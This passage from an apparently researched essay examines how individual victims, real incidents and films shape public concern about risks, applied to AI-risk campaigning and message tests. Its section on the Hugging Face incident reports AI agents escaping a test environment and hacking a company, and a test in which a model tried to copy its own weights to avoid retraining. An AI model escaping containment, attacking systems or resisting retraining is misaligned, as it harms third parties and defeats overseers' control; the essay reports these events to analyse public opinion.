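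Another team repeated a 2005 experiment about giving to sick children who needed an expensive drug, with 1,835 participants instead of the original 120. Reading about one child rather than eight made no detectable difference to Americans' willingness to give, and neither did seeing the children's names, ages and pictures. The participants only imagined giving away $5, so the result is weaker evidence about generosity than an experiment with real money would be. But *The elusive power of the individual victim*, a set of experiments from 2018, also found no advantage for appeals about one victim, whether the outcome was donations, volunteering or support for a policy.

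An appeal can stir more emotion yet leave people less willing to donate. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that a photograph and description of a child affected people's emotions but did not make them more willing to donate. In one of the paper's studies, some participants read a personal letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer, and others read about a hospital's work. The letter had a stronger emotional effect, but its readers were less willing to give.

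Psychic numbing has somewhat better support than the identifiable victim effect. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples and 13,259 people, found that people tended to help less when there were more victims. Selective publication of the studies it combined could have inflated this result.

One version of the identifiable victim effect bears directly on hypothetical risk. Small and Loewenstein had earlier asked people to donate to Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for poor families. Some people learned that the charity had already chosen the family they would help, and others that it would choose later. Neither group learned anything about the family, but people gave more when it had already been chosen. The victims of a future AI disaster are like the family that had not yet been chosen. Given what happened to the related findings, this one needs a large replication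 before anyone relies on it.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

In all these experiments, the researchers hand participants the appeal, so everyone reads it. Outside the laboratory, most appeals go unread, and a story about a single victim may matter mainly because newspapers print it and people pass it on.

On September 2, 2015, Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy, drowned with his mother and brother while trying to reach Europe. News reports often called him Aylan. More than 20 million people saw a photograph of his body on social media, and the next day it was on front pages around the world. By then, the war in Syria had lasted over four years and killed an estimated 250,000 people.

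In 2017 Slovic and several colleagues published an analysis of what happened after the photograph appeared. Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" rose sharply, then declined over the following weeks but stayed above their August level. The researchers also obtained records from a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees, which had opened a month before the photograph.

| Period | Average donated per day, Swedish kronor | Compared with the week before |
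|---|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 | 1 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 | 56 times |
| Second week after | 404,626 | 12 times |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 | 1.7 times |

The number of donations rose even more, to over 100 times its earlier level. By the sixth week, the amounts donated were no longer reliably different from those before the photograph. The need had not fallen, since between 36,000 and 40,000 refugees a month sought asylum in Sweden throughout the period.

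The fund gained more lasting support from monthly donors. Their number rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and almost all were still giving in January. Slovic and colleagues put the dropouts at 0.02%, which would be less than one person, so they probably meant 2%. It seems a charity can keep much of the support from a brief wave of sympathy if it offers people a way to give regularly before the sympathy fades.

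The rise in donations to the Swedish fund was so large, and came so soon after the photograph of Alan Kurdi, that it is hard to explain without the photograph. The picture was so widely seen that there is no control group, and other factors may have contributed. Refugees were already a leading story in Europe that summer, and the Red Cross may have advertised more once the money started to arrive. But a week before Kurdi died, Austrian police had found 71 refugees dead in an abandoned truck. That news was also shocking, and the fund was still receiving very little.

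Policy changed less than giving did. Several countries relaxed their refugee rules for a time. But another 2,510 people died in boat disasters between January and May 2016, and the boy's father said his son had "died for nothing". Ordinary citizens could donate money but could not stop the war. Slovic and colleagues conclude that sympathy creates a short period in which governments might act, and that it achieves little if no workable plan is ready. AI campaigners would face the same problem after a shocking event.

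### Pictures of climate change

Climate campaigners have had to choose pictures for a danger that is partly in the future, and the choice involves a trade-off. In 2013 the geographer Saffron O'Neill and colleagues reported a study in which people in Australia, Britain and the United States sorted climate images by how important each one made climate change seem, and by how able it made them feel to do something about it.

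Pictures of climate impacts, such as floods, made climate change seem important but left people feeling less able to act. Pictures of energy solutions, such as solar panels, made them feel more able to act. Pictures of politicians and celebrities made the issue seem less important. In 2009, O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole had similarly found that frightening images caught people's attention but left them feeling powerless and distant from the problem. The studies used small groups and compared images with one another, so they show how pictures make people feel but not what people do afterward.

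*Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) tested images on a measure closer to action, with help from the protest group Extinction Rebellion. The randomized trial showed over 350,000 Facebook users near Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford an advertisement for a local talk on climate change. Each advertisement showed flooding, a protest or a diverse group of participants, and its wording either politely asked people to come or urged them to.

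Urging people worked better than asking them, especially with the picture of flooding. The most effective wording told people not to "stand by idly". The team's earlier interviews had led them to expect that a polite request would work. In her own account of the trial, *Tell, don't ask* (2026), Shreedhar suggests that the tone has to match the situation, because a gentle invitation beside a picture of a flood makes the emergency seem less believable.

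The trial and O'Neill's studies may be compatible. A picture of a flood can make people feel helpless on its own, but less so when the advertisement also invites them to a nearby meeting. To test this, researchers would have to show the picture with and without the invitation, but every advertisement in the trial included one.

The advertisements worked best in Birmingham and worst in Cardiff, although Cardiff faces the greater flood risk. Shreedhar argues that a local danger moves people only if they know about it and connect it with climate change. Someone also has to connect local dangers with AI, which is probably harder when no comparable disaster has happened.

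A click on the advertisement is also a very small action, and someone may click out of curiosity or annoyance. The researchers could not measure how many people came to the talks. Advertising platforms tend to show each advertisement to the users most likely to respond, so two pictures can reach different kinds of people even when the researchers have set up a fair comparison.

### Vivid stories about AI

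The closest test of how stories about individual victims affect concern about AI is an honours thesis, which its researchers summarized on an internet forum. They wrote short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. The researchers asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia how concerned they were, gave each person one story to read and then asked again.

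Concern rose after every story, and rose more after the stories about individuals. The researchers attribute the larger increase to readers finding those stories more vivid, but in a diagram caption they describe the same stories as *less* vivid.

The way they coded the data probably explains the contradiction. In the main analysis, they coded an individual victim as 1 and statistics as 2, so the estimated effect of −0.06 means that concern was 0.06 points lower for statistics than for an individual. The diagram uses 0 and 1, but the individual still has the lower number. A negative effect on vividness would therefore again mean that the statistical stories were less vivid, and whoever wrote the caption seems to have read the minus sign backward. The text and the main analysis agree, so the results do favor individual victims.

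The advantage is very small. With a standard error of 0.03, the 95% range runs from almost zero to about 0.12 points, which is consistent with the tiny effects in research on donations. The rise in concern after every story is also hard to interpret, because nobody in the study read an unrelated text. Some people may have reported more concern the second time because the first questions had started them thinking about AI.

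The evidence that vividness explains the difference is weaker than the evidence that the difference exists. Readers received stories at random, but vividness was not randomly assigned, so people who were worried by a story for some other reason may have called it vivid afterward.

The most compelling story was about one victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. The other stories came from news reports, but this one was invented and set in the future. A story can therefore hold people's attention even if the harm it describes has not happened. However, chemical weapons are frightening in themselves, so the subject may have mattered more than the focus on one victim. The nerve agent is also much easier to picture than loss of control over AI.

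A reader on the forum objected to the study's aim, arguing that measuring concern is reasonable only if people come away understanding something true. The researchers agreed that vividness can go too far, and mentioned the possible effect of the television series *Chernobyl* on opinion about nuclear power.

A reader can also become the victim in the story. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write about their own lives in a possible future. They tested it on cuts to science funding with 1,007 people and on cyberattacks against satellites with 894. Some participants wrote such a story, some read an expert's account of the same risk, and others used the system to write about something unrelated.

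The personal stories made the risks feel closer than the expert's account did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Compared with unrelated writing, the gains were 0.80 and 0.90. The system supplied most of the concrete detail, and participants added their own point of view and emotions. People who disliked AI also felt closer to the risks after using it.

These effects are much larger than the one in the forum study, but they are effects on how close people feel to a risk, which is different from how much they worry about it. The letters from the future that Powdthavee and colleagues tested raised empathy without raising donations or policy support. The technique would suit AI risk well because it needs no past disaster. People could also use it to make an unlikely danger feel real, since the system can write just as concretely about something that will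 never happen.

### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

The people most closely associated with harm from AI are two American teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, both died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Their parents sued the companies behind the chatbots, alleging that the products had contributed to the deaths, and later spoke about their sons before a US Senate committee. Most newspaper readers learned about Setzer in October 2024 and about Raine in August 2025.

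The two boys have become prominent symbols of what chatbots might do to children. People know their names, ages and faces, and each case involves a particular product and a grieving family. Parents can imagine the loss without knowing how AI works. Trippenbach and colleagues report that focus group members repeatedly brought up both cases as examples of the worst that could happen. Children are also a strong theme in their message test.

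Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, but stayed very low even then. The Bletchley Park summit that November made little difference. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped when the press covered the death of a Belgian man in April 2023, jumped again when it covered Setzer's death, and jumped most when it covered Raine's. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with coverage of Raine.

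Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the death of one teenager raised public interest in regulation more than years of warnings about extinction. The timing supports this conclusion, but California's legislature was also voting on AI bills in September 2025, and people following those bills may have made some of the searches.

The comparison between phrases is weaker still. Google Trends shows how popular a search is relative to the highest point on the chart, not how many people made it. "AI extinction" is also an unusual search. Someone worried about extinction might type "AI takeover" or "will AI kill us" instead, and the chart would not include those searches. A search for "AI suicide" could come from a frightened parent, a journalist or a student writing an essay, any of whom may not want a new law. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that searches are volatile, react to news coverage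 and do not necessarily predict lasting mobilization.

Two deaths also cannot show how common such harm is. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the availability heuristic, which is judging how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind. They expect the Raine case to make people think such deaths are more common than they may be, but they still consider such stories useful for making AI more salient. Accurate reporting of a real death can therefore mislead people about the average user's risk. A campaigner could correct this by giving the number of users along with the story. If Small and colleagues were right about adding statistics, this would reduce sympathy somewhat, but the failed replication suggests that the effect may be small.

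There is limited evidence on how long the public's attention lasted. The search data end within about five weeks of the first reports on Raine, while donations after the Kurdi photograph took about six weeks to return to normal. The focus groups offer a small clue, because their members still named Setzer at least ten months after the coverage of him. The groups must have met after the news of Raine's death, since members mentioned him too.

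## Real incidents and films as evidence of a risk that has not happened

The deaths of young chatbot users gave people a real harm to picture. Loss of control over advanced AI has no such victims yet, so people who warn about it often point to a real incident that resembles an early stage of the danger, or to a film that shows its final stage.

Both substitutes depend on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named it in 1973. In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of the 99 people asked whether the list had more women or more men, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Those names were easier to recall, so the listeners thought there were more of them.

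Judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because people tend to remember common things more easily than rare ones. But nobody can recall an example of something that has never happened, so a new danger may seem unlikely whether its true probability is 0.1% or 50%. A single memorable incident can then make people overestimate the danger.

### The Hugging Face incident

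In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. METR later found that about 700 AI agents had taken part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

In the incident, AI systems escaped from where people had put them and did harm, which is part of what safety campaigners fear. They also fear that nobody will be able to stop such systems, which did not happen in this case.

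A reasonable person might still change her mind somewhat. Suppose Ruth, the invented survey respondent, had put the chance of eventually losing control of AI at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If she thinks such an incident is twice as likely in a world where that will happen as in one where it won't, her odds should become 2 to 9, or about 18%. If she jumps to 60% because the story is vivid, the availability heuristic probably explains the rest of the increase.

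Someone who expected such incidents whether or not the risk is real would hardly change their estimate. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that AI models had behaved worryingly before. In a 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, after being led to believe that a hostile actor would retrain it. But researchers had caught those earlier cases in controlled tests, whereas the Hugging Face attack hit another company.

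### The Engagious dial tests

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American focus group firm Engagious, describes two rounds of tests of messages about AI risk, held on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which parts of a message appeal to them. Each round had separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

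Engagious expected people to take catastrophic risks more seriously if the script first showed that it understood their present concerns. It would then move from the catastrophic risks to the need for regulation. The six policies it proposed were:

- Department of Energy tests of AI systems
- mandatory reporting of worrying incidents by AI companies
- a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis
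- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centers

People in the first round supported these policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The script was less successful at making catastrophe seem plausible. Its case for worrying was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

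For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. In the script, this account followed the present problems of jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy. The script then covered people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or gain control over others, and finally AI itself as a threat.

| | First round | Second round |
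|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| Argument about AI's effect on people | It makes them dumber | It is dehumanizing |
| Likeness to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |
| Response to the catastrophic risks | Seemed like conjecture, especially to conservatives | Much more plausible, and many people were horrified |

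Engagious calls the effect of the incident "sizable" and says it had not foreseen that the script would need a real example. Most people in the second round had not heard of the incident, although OpenAI had disclosed its role on July 21, a week before the first round (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The incident therefore did little to strengthen the message until someone told participants about it.

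Even after the second script, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them competently.

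Engagious also tested an optimistic script opposing the safety message. People did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This result is weak evidence about what a well-funded industry campaign could achieve, because the firm describes many of the script's arguments as weak.

The incident may not explain all of the improvement between rounds. "AI is dehumanizing" scored much better than "AI is making people dumber", which AI users did not think applied to them. A script that people like more at the start may also persuade them more later. Removing the executives could have helped too. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

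Engagious also did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the August groups may have differed from the July groups or have seen more alarming news. It does not report the size of the groups or their dial scores. If each group had eight people, each round would have had 32. A comparison that small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is far larger than the effects of most messages. People in a focus group also influence one another, which makes the result even less certain.

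A better test would randomly assign people to hear the executives' warnings, the incident, both or neither, with the rest of the script unchanged. About 800 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from either the warnings or the incident. Until someone runs this test, the Engagious result is promising but unconfirmed, though it is consistent with the availability heuristic.

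### Polls before and after the disclosure

Any effect of the incident on national opinion was too small or too specific for most polls to show. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) puts the figure at 44% a year earlier, so the rise came before the incident.

Other questions show a similar pattern. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of voters in October said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, about the same as in August 2025. In *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, Weimer (2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll from around June 1 in which three-quarters of Americans thought AI could not make ethical decisions. A few days after the disclosure, 73% told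 YouGov (2026) that they had no trust in AI to make ethical decisions.

Opinion on the pace of development was also steady after the incident. In the same YouGov poll, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% told another pollster that it was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that the share who saw AI's effect on society as negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. This apparent increase is hard to interpret. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, chance alone could easily produce a three-point change. Both polls also came after the disclosure. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over the danger of extinction and major AI companies were calling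 for a slowdown, so the incident was not the only possible cause.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found a larger change. The share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in summer 2026. Much of the increase could have happened before the incident. The 2026 survey ran from July 5 to August 1, and the disclosure came partway through. Comparing people who answered before July 21 with those who answered afterward would give a better estimate of the disclosure's effect than comparing two separate polls, provided the two groups were otherwise similar.

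People may also have drawn a narrow lesson from the incident. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 33% for human extinction. Without an earlier poll, we can't tell whether the hacking figure had risen. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

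Support for regulation did not depend much on an incident. In June, before the attack, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative they were offered. The institute campaigns for such rules and wrote the alternatives, but first-round participants in the Engagious tests also backed specific rules without being convinced that a catastrophe would happen.

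### From an event to a policy

An incident can change policy without changing poll results much if it gets the attention of politicians and organized groups. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, adds that such events are rare and harmful, and that they can reveal potential future harms as well as current ones. The link to future harms makes the idea useful for hypothetical risk, because a fairly small accident can draw attention to the possibility of a much larger one.

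In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland (1998) describes what happens after such an event. The public and politicians learn of it at about the same time, so those who usually manage the issue have little chance to prepare. Groups that want change then try to expand the issue by presenting the event as a sign of a wider failure, while groups that prefer existing policy try to contain the issue by presenting the event as a freak accident or a problem already solved.

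In John Kingdon's theory, policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together. A focusing event gets the problem recognized, but someone must already have a proposal, and politicians must have a reason to adopt it before attention fades.

Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. Environmental groups used the disaster to press for action, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

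Many events lack at least one of these ingredients. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes had an organized community of scientists and engineers who could turn a disaster into proposals, while hurricanes had much less of one. One disaster can also distract from another. Research described in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* found that the focus on homeland security after September 11, 2001 reduced attention to natural hazards, which contributed to the failures after Hurricane Katrina. Birkland's later work argues that governments learn from experience accumulated over several disasters, so an event that seems to change nothing may still affect how they respond to the next one.

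The Hugging Face incident started some of this process. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covers it alongside two open letters, one urging control over the pace of AI development and the other defending models that anyone can download. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* covers a dispute over whether OpenAI's announcement was advertising. That suspicion would help contain the issue. Alabama opened an investigation, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

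By early October, however, Congress had not agreed on any legislation. Six leading AI developers had accepted voluntary safety principles, but CNA reports that there was no stated penalty for breaking them. There were many proposals and voters liked them, so politics was probably the main obstacle. The incident also left no grieving families to lobby Congress and appear on television.

### *The Day After*

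A film can show an entire catastrophe that has not happened. *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on November 20, 1983, portrays a nuclear attack on the United States through the lives of people in Kansas and Missouri. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million. The film's 46 rating and 62 share mean that 46% of homes with a television were tuned to it, as were 62% of homes with a set switched on.

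Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as proof that a film can raise an issue's salience and mobilize the public. The evidence is better for salience than for mobilization.

In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the night *The Day After* was broadcast, before and after the film. They also examined communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform people's views of weapons or nuclear war, and no new movement followed. The one surprising change was a rise in support for President Reagan, because many people had expected the film to turn the public against the arms race.

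*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) found more change because it measured other outcomes. Households were surveyed two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterward. The film and the controversy around it affected the salience of nuclear war and how people felt about it. People thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to. They also felt less able to help prevent one through political action, yet were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities. That increase was greatest among those who had watched the film.

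These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people must feel they can make a difference before they will act, but the survey measured only intentions. Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity had affected these people. Real events may also have affected them. Two days after the broadcast, West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles, and the next day Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks. The telephone survey conducted on the night of the broadcast avoids most of this problem but would miss any effect that took longer to develop.

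The film may have mattered more through its effect on one viewer, President Reagan. In *The Day After*, an article named after the film, Craig (2023) argues that the events of that fall, including Reagan's viewing of it, led to a sharp reversal in his rhetoric and policy. Reagan saw the film at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". But in the diary entry that Mental Floss quotes, he also concluded that the country must do everything it could to have a deterrent. That was already his policy, so the entry does not show that the film changed his mind.

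Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the success of both the antinuclear movement and *The Day After* to people's familiarity with bombed cities. No AI takeover has happened, so a film about one might have less effect.

This is plausible for Europe and Japan, but less so for the film's American audience. Bombers had not destroyed any city on the US mainland, and most Americans in 1983 had been born after the war. They knew nuclear destruction largely from photographs, school lessons and other films. If secondhand knowledge was enough for them, people could in principle learn to picture an AI disaster in the same way. The nuclear freeze movement was also well established before the broadcast, so viewers already had organizations to join.

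### Other films and what people did afterward

Documentaries give a better idea of whether a film leads to action. Trippenbach and colleagues list several, including *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found that people leaving the cinema knew more, were more concerned and were more willing to reduce their emissions than people going in. But in a second study, she found that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action a month later.

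Grant Jacobsen, an economist, looked at actual purchases instead. In the two months after the film's release, people living within ten miles of a cinema that showed it bought about 50% more voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments to reduce emissions elsewhere. He found little evidence that the increase lasted a year. Few people bought offsets at all, so the 50% rise involved a very small part of the public.

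The evidence on films about AI is much thinner. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2024 study suggesting that *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong, influences public discussion of technology. But people can discuss an episode without becoming more worried about AI. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues reported in 2016 that older Americans who could recall more films with robots were less anxious about robots. This was a correlation, and anxious people may avoid such films, but it is a reason to doubt that every story about machines increases fear.

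### Does *Terminator* help?

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up *Terminator* in an interview for an Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times, and said that people relate to it. The film had given him a picture of the danger but apparently no reason to act. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he said he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

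Experiments on imagination explain why a picture might still help. In 1978 John Carroll reported that people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought a Carter victory more likely than did people who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Steven Sherman and colleagues later asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Imagining the disease made it seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Asking people to imagine an incomprehensible superintelligence might therefore make the risk seem less likely, while a familiar film could make the risk easier to imagine.

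*Terminator* makes a particular version of the danger easy to imagine, with killer robots and time travel that have little to do with an AI system that breaks into computers. Someone who knows that such robots do not exist may dismiss the whole subject. People can dismiss real events too. Platformer describes several dismissals of the Hugging Face attack, including the suggestion that the models had merely learned from hacker stories and science fiction, which, even if true, would not change the fact that the attack happened.

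Engagious's second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, and people responded by naming *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The firm thinks the acknowledgment may have given them a familiar reference point. It may also have prompted them to list films they would not otherwise have mentioned. The comparison did not stop them from taking the risk seriously, perhaps because they had just heard about a real incident. The test cannot show whether the acknowledgment would help without a real incident.

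The choice of film probably matters too. In *2001*, a spaceship's computer disobeys its crew, and in the recent *Mission: Impossible* films, an AI infiltrates computer networks around the world. Both threats are closer than a robot with a gun to what safety campaigners describe. President Biden watched the first of these *Mission: Impossible* films at Camp David in 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, but his staff had been working on it for months.

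## Which AI harms move people: the message tests compared

Campaigners can warn about lost jobs, lonely teenagers, water shortages or human extinction. Researchers use message tests to compare how people respond to such warnings, through random assignment, forced choice or moment-by-moment rating. Engagious had people rate one long script moment by moment, while other researchers have compared the harms with one another.

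Extinction ranked last in both an American and a British test of a wide range of harms, but the top-ranked harm differed between the two. Experiments that measured people's views of the danger, rather than their willingness to act, found that extinction warnings do make people take the danger more seriously.

### Eighteen messages and a forced choice

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

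The study used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling items from small sets. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages, which prevents them from giving nearly all of them high marks, as they often do when rating messages one at a time.

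Each person saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, counting repeats. With 1,063 people that makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,543 for each message. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

The counts below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
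| Jobs | 1,240 | 640 | +0.17 |
| Children | 1,100 | 700 | +0.11 |
| Mental health | 880 | 880 | 0 |
| Extinction | 620 | 1,220 | −0.17 |

If people chose at random, they would pick each message as most compelling about 886 times and as least compelling about as often, so its score would be close to zero. In a test this large, chance would usually move a score by no more than 0.02 to 0.04, depending on how consistently each person answers. MaxDiff is therefore good at ranking messages.

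The test cannot show whether any of the messages works. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the average score is always zero, whether all 18 messages would get people to visit their representative's office or none would. An extinction message that persuaded many people would still come last if the other 17 persuaded more. The test also had no control group, and it recorded what people found compelling, not what they did.

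Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often chose inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest overall. It ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

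Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can pull down the theme's average. This happened to mental health, where people disliked a message about an AI therapist that had made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Extinction might also have done better with better messages. It ranked low in group after group, but every group read the same three messages, so the wording could still be the reason.

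The result supports the strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. But they take the extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

### The British trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, reported a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. According to the organization's account, published by ZNetwork, it tested 11 arguments about harm from AI, including surveillance, biased algorithms, job losses and extinction, to see which made people willing to act.

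Environmental harm scored highest on an index of willingness to act, at 100, followed by jobs at 58, damage to relationships at 38 and extinction at 14. Because the top score is exactly 100, the researchers probably rescaled the results to the leading argument. If so, the index shows how strong the arguments are relative to each other, but not how strong any of them is on its own.

The scores show how the arguments' effects compare with one another, but not how large those effects were. If the environmental argument raised willingness to act by one point on a ten-point scale and the extinction argument raised it by 0.14, they would score 100 and 14. The scores would be the same if the increases were 0.1 and 0.014, which would be too small for a campaigner to notice. A score of 14 therefore does not mean that 14% of people would act, or that readers of the extinction argument were only a seventh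 as willing to act as readers of the environmental one.

The order in the middle of the ranking may also be unreliable. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each, and two arguments would have to differ by about 0.16 standard deviations before chance became an unlikely explanation. If environment and extinction, the two ends of the ranking, were 0.3 standard deviations apart, jobs and relationships would be only 0.07 apart.

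Unlike the American test, the trial gave participants a real action to take, and more than a quarter signed a petition for AI regulation. That figure combines everyone in the study, so it shows that many people will sign after reading about AI harms, but not which harm persuaded them.

Social Change Lab has links to the climate movement. Its funding proposal for this research, *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Manifund), lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors and notes that the lab's founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion. The fund now gives more than a third of its grants to groups organizing around data centers and AI. Random assignment prevents researchers from giving the environmental argument a friendlier audience, but they could still write a better text for it. However, the lab also promised practical help to AI safety campaigners, some of whom would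 have welcomed a good result for the extinction message.

### Why jobs lead one ranking and not the other

| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Britain |
| Number of people | 1,063 | 3,467 |
| Method | Choosing between short messages | Randomized trial of longer arguments |
| Main outcome | How compelling a message seems | Willingness to act |
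| Environmental harm | Not tested | First |
| Jobs | First of six themes | 58 out of 100 |
| Extinction | Last of six themes | Last of 11 arguments |

The American test did not include the environment among its six themes. If it had, jobs might have come second there as well. Social Change Lab's list also included other strong themes. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes a large message test by a British group, which seems to be Social Change Lab's, and says that AI-enabled warfare also did better than extinction.

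The two tests also measured different outcomes. A threat to someone's income is compelling, but it may not seem like a reason to sign a petition. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Social Change Lab similarly found that job losses are the AI harm people most often mention unprompted, but that they increased people's willingness to act much less than environmental harm did. Residents facing a planned data center, by contrast, have a decision to oppose and officials to write to.

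Country and timing may have contributed. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that inflation and living costs made Americans especially receptive to messages about jobs, and Britons may have had other worries. The published results cannot separate these explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to give the same messages to people in both countries, include a group that reads nothing about AI, and count petition signatures for each message.

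Extinction ranked last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries, so that result is more convincing than the order of the harms at the top. But both tests compared extinction with harms that are easier to picture and closer to people's lives. Neither shows that reading about extinction makes people less willing to act than reading nothing.

### Anger and fear

Social Change Lab found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with willingness to act, ahead of fear and anxiety. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and on harms to others they felt responsible for.

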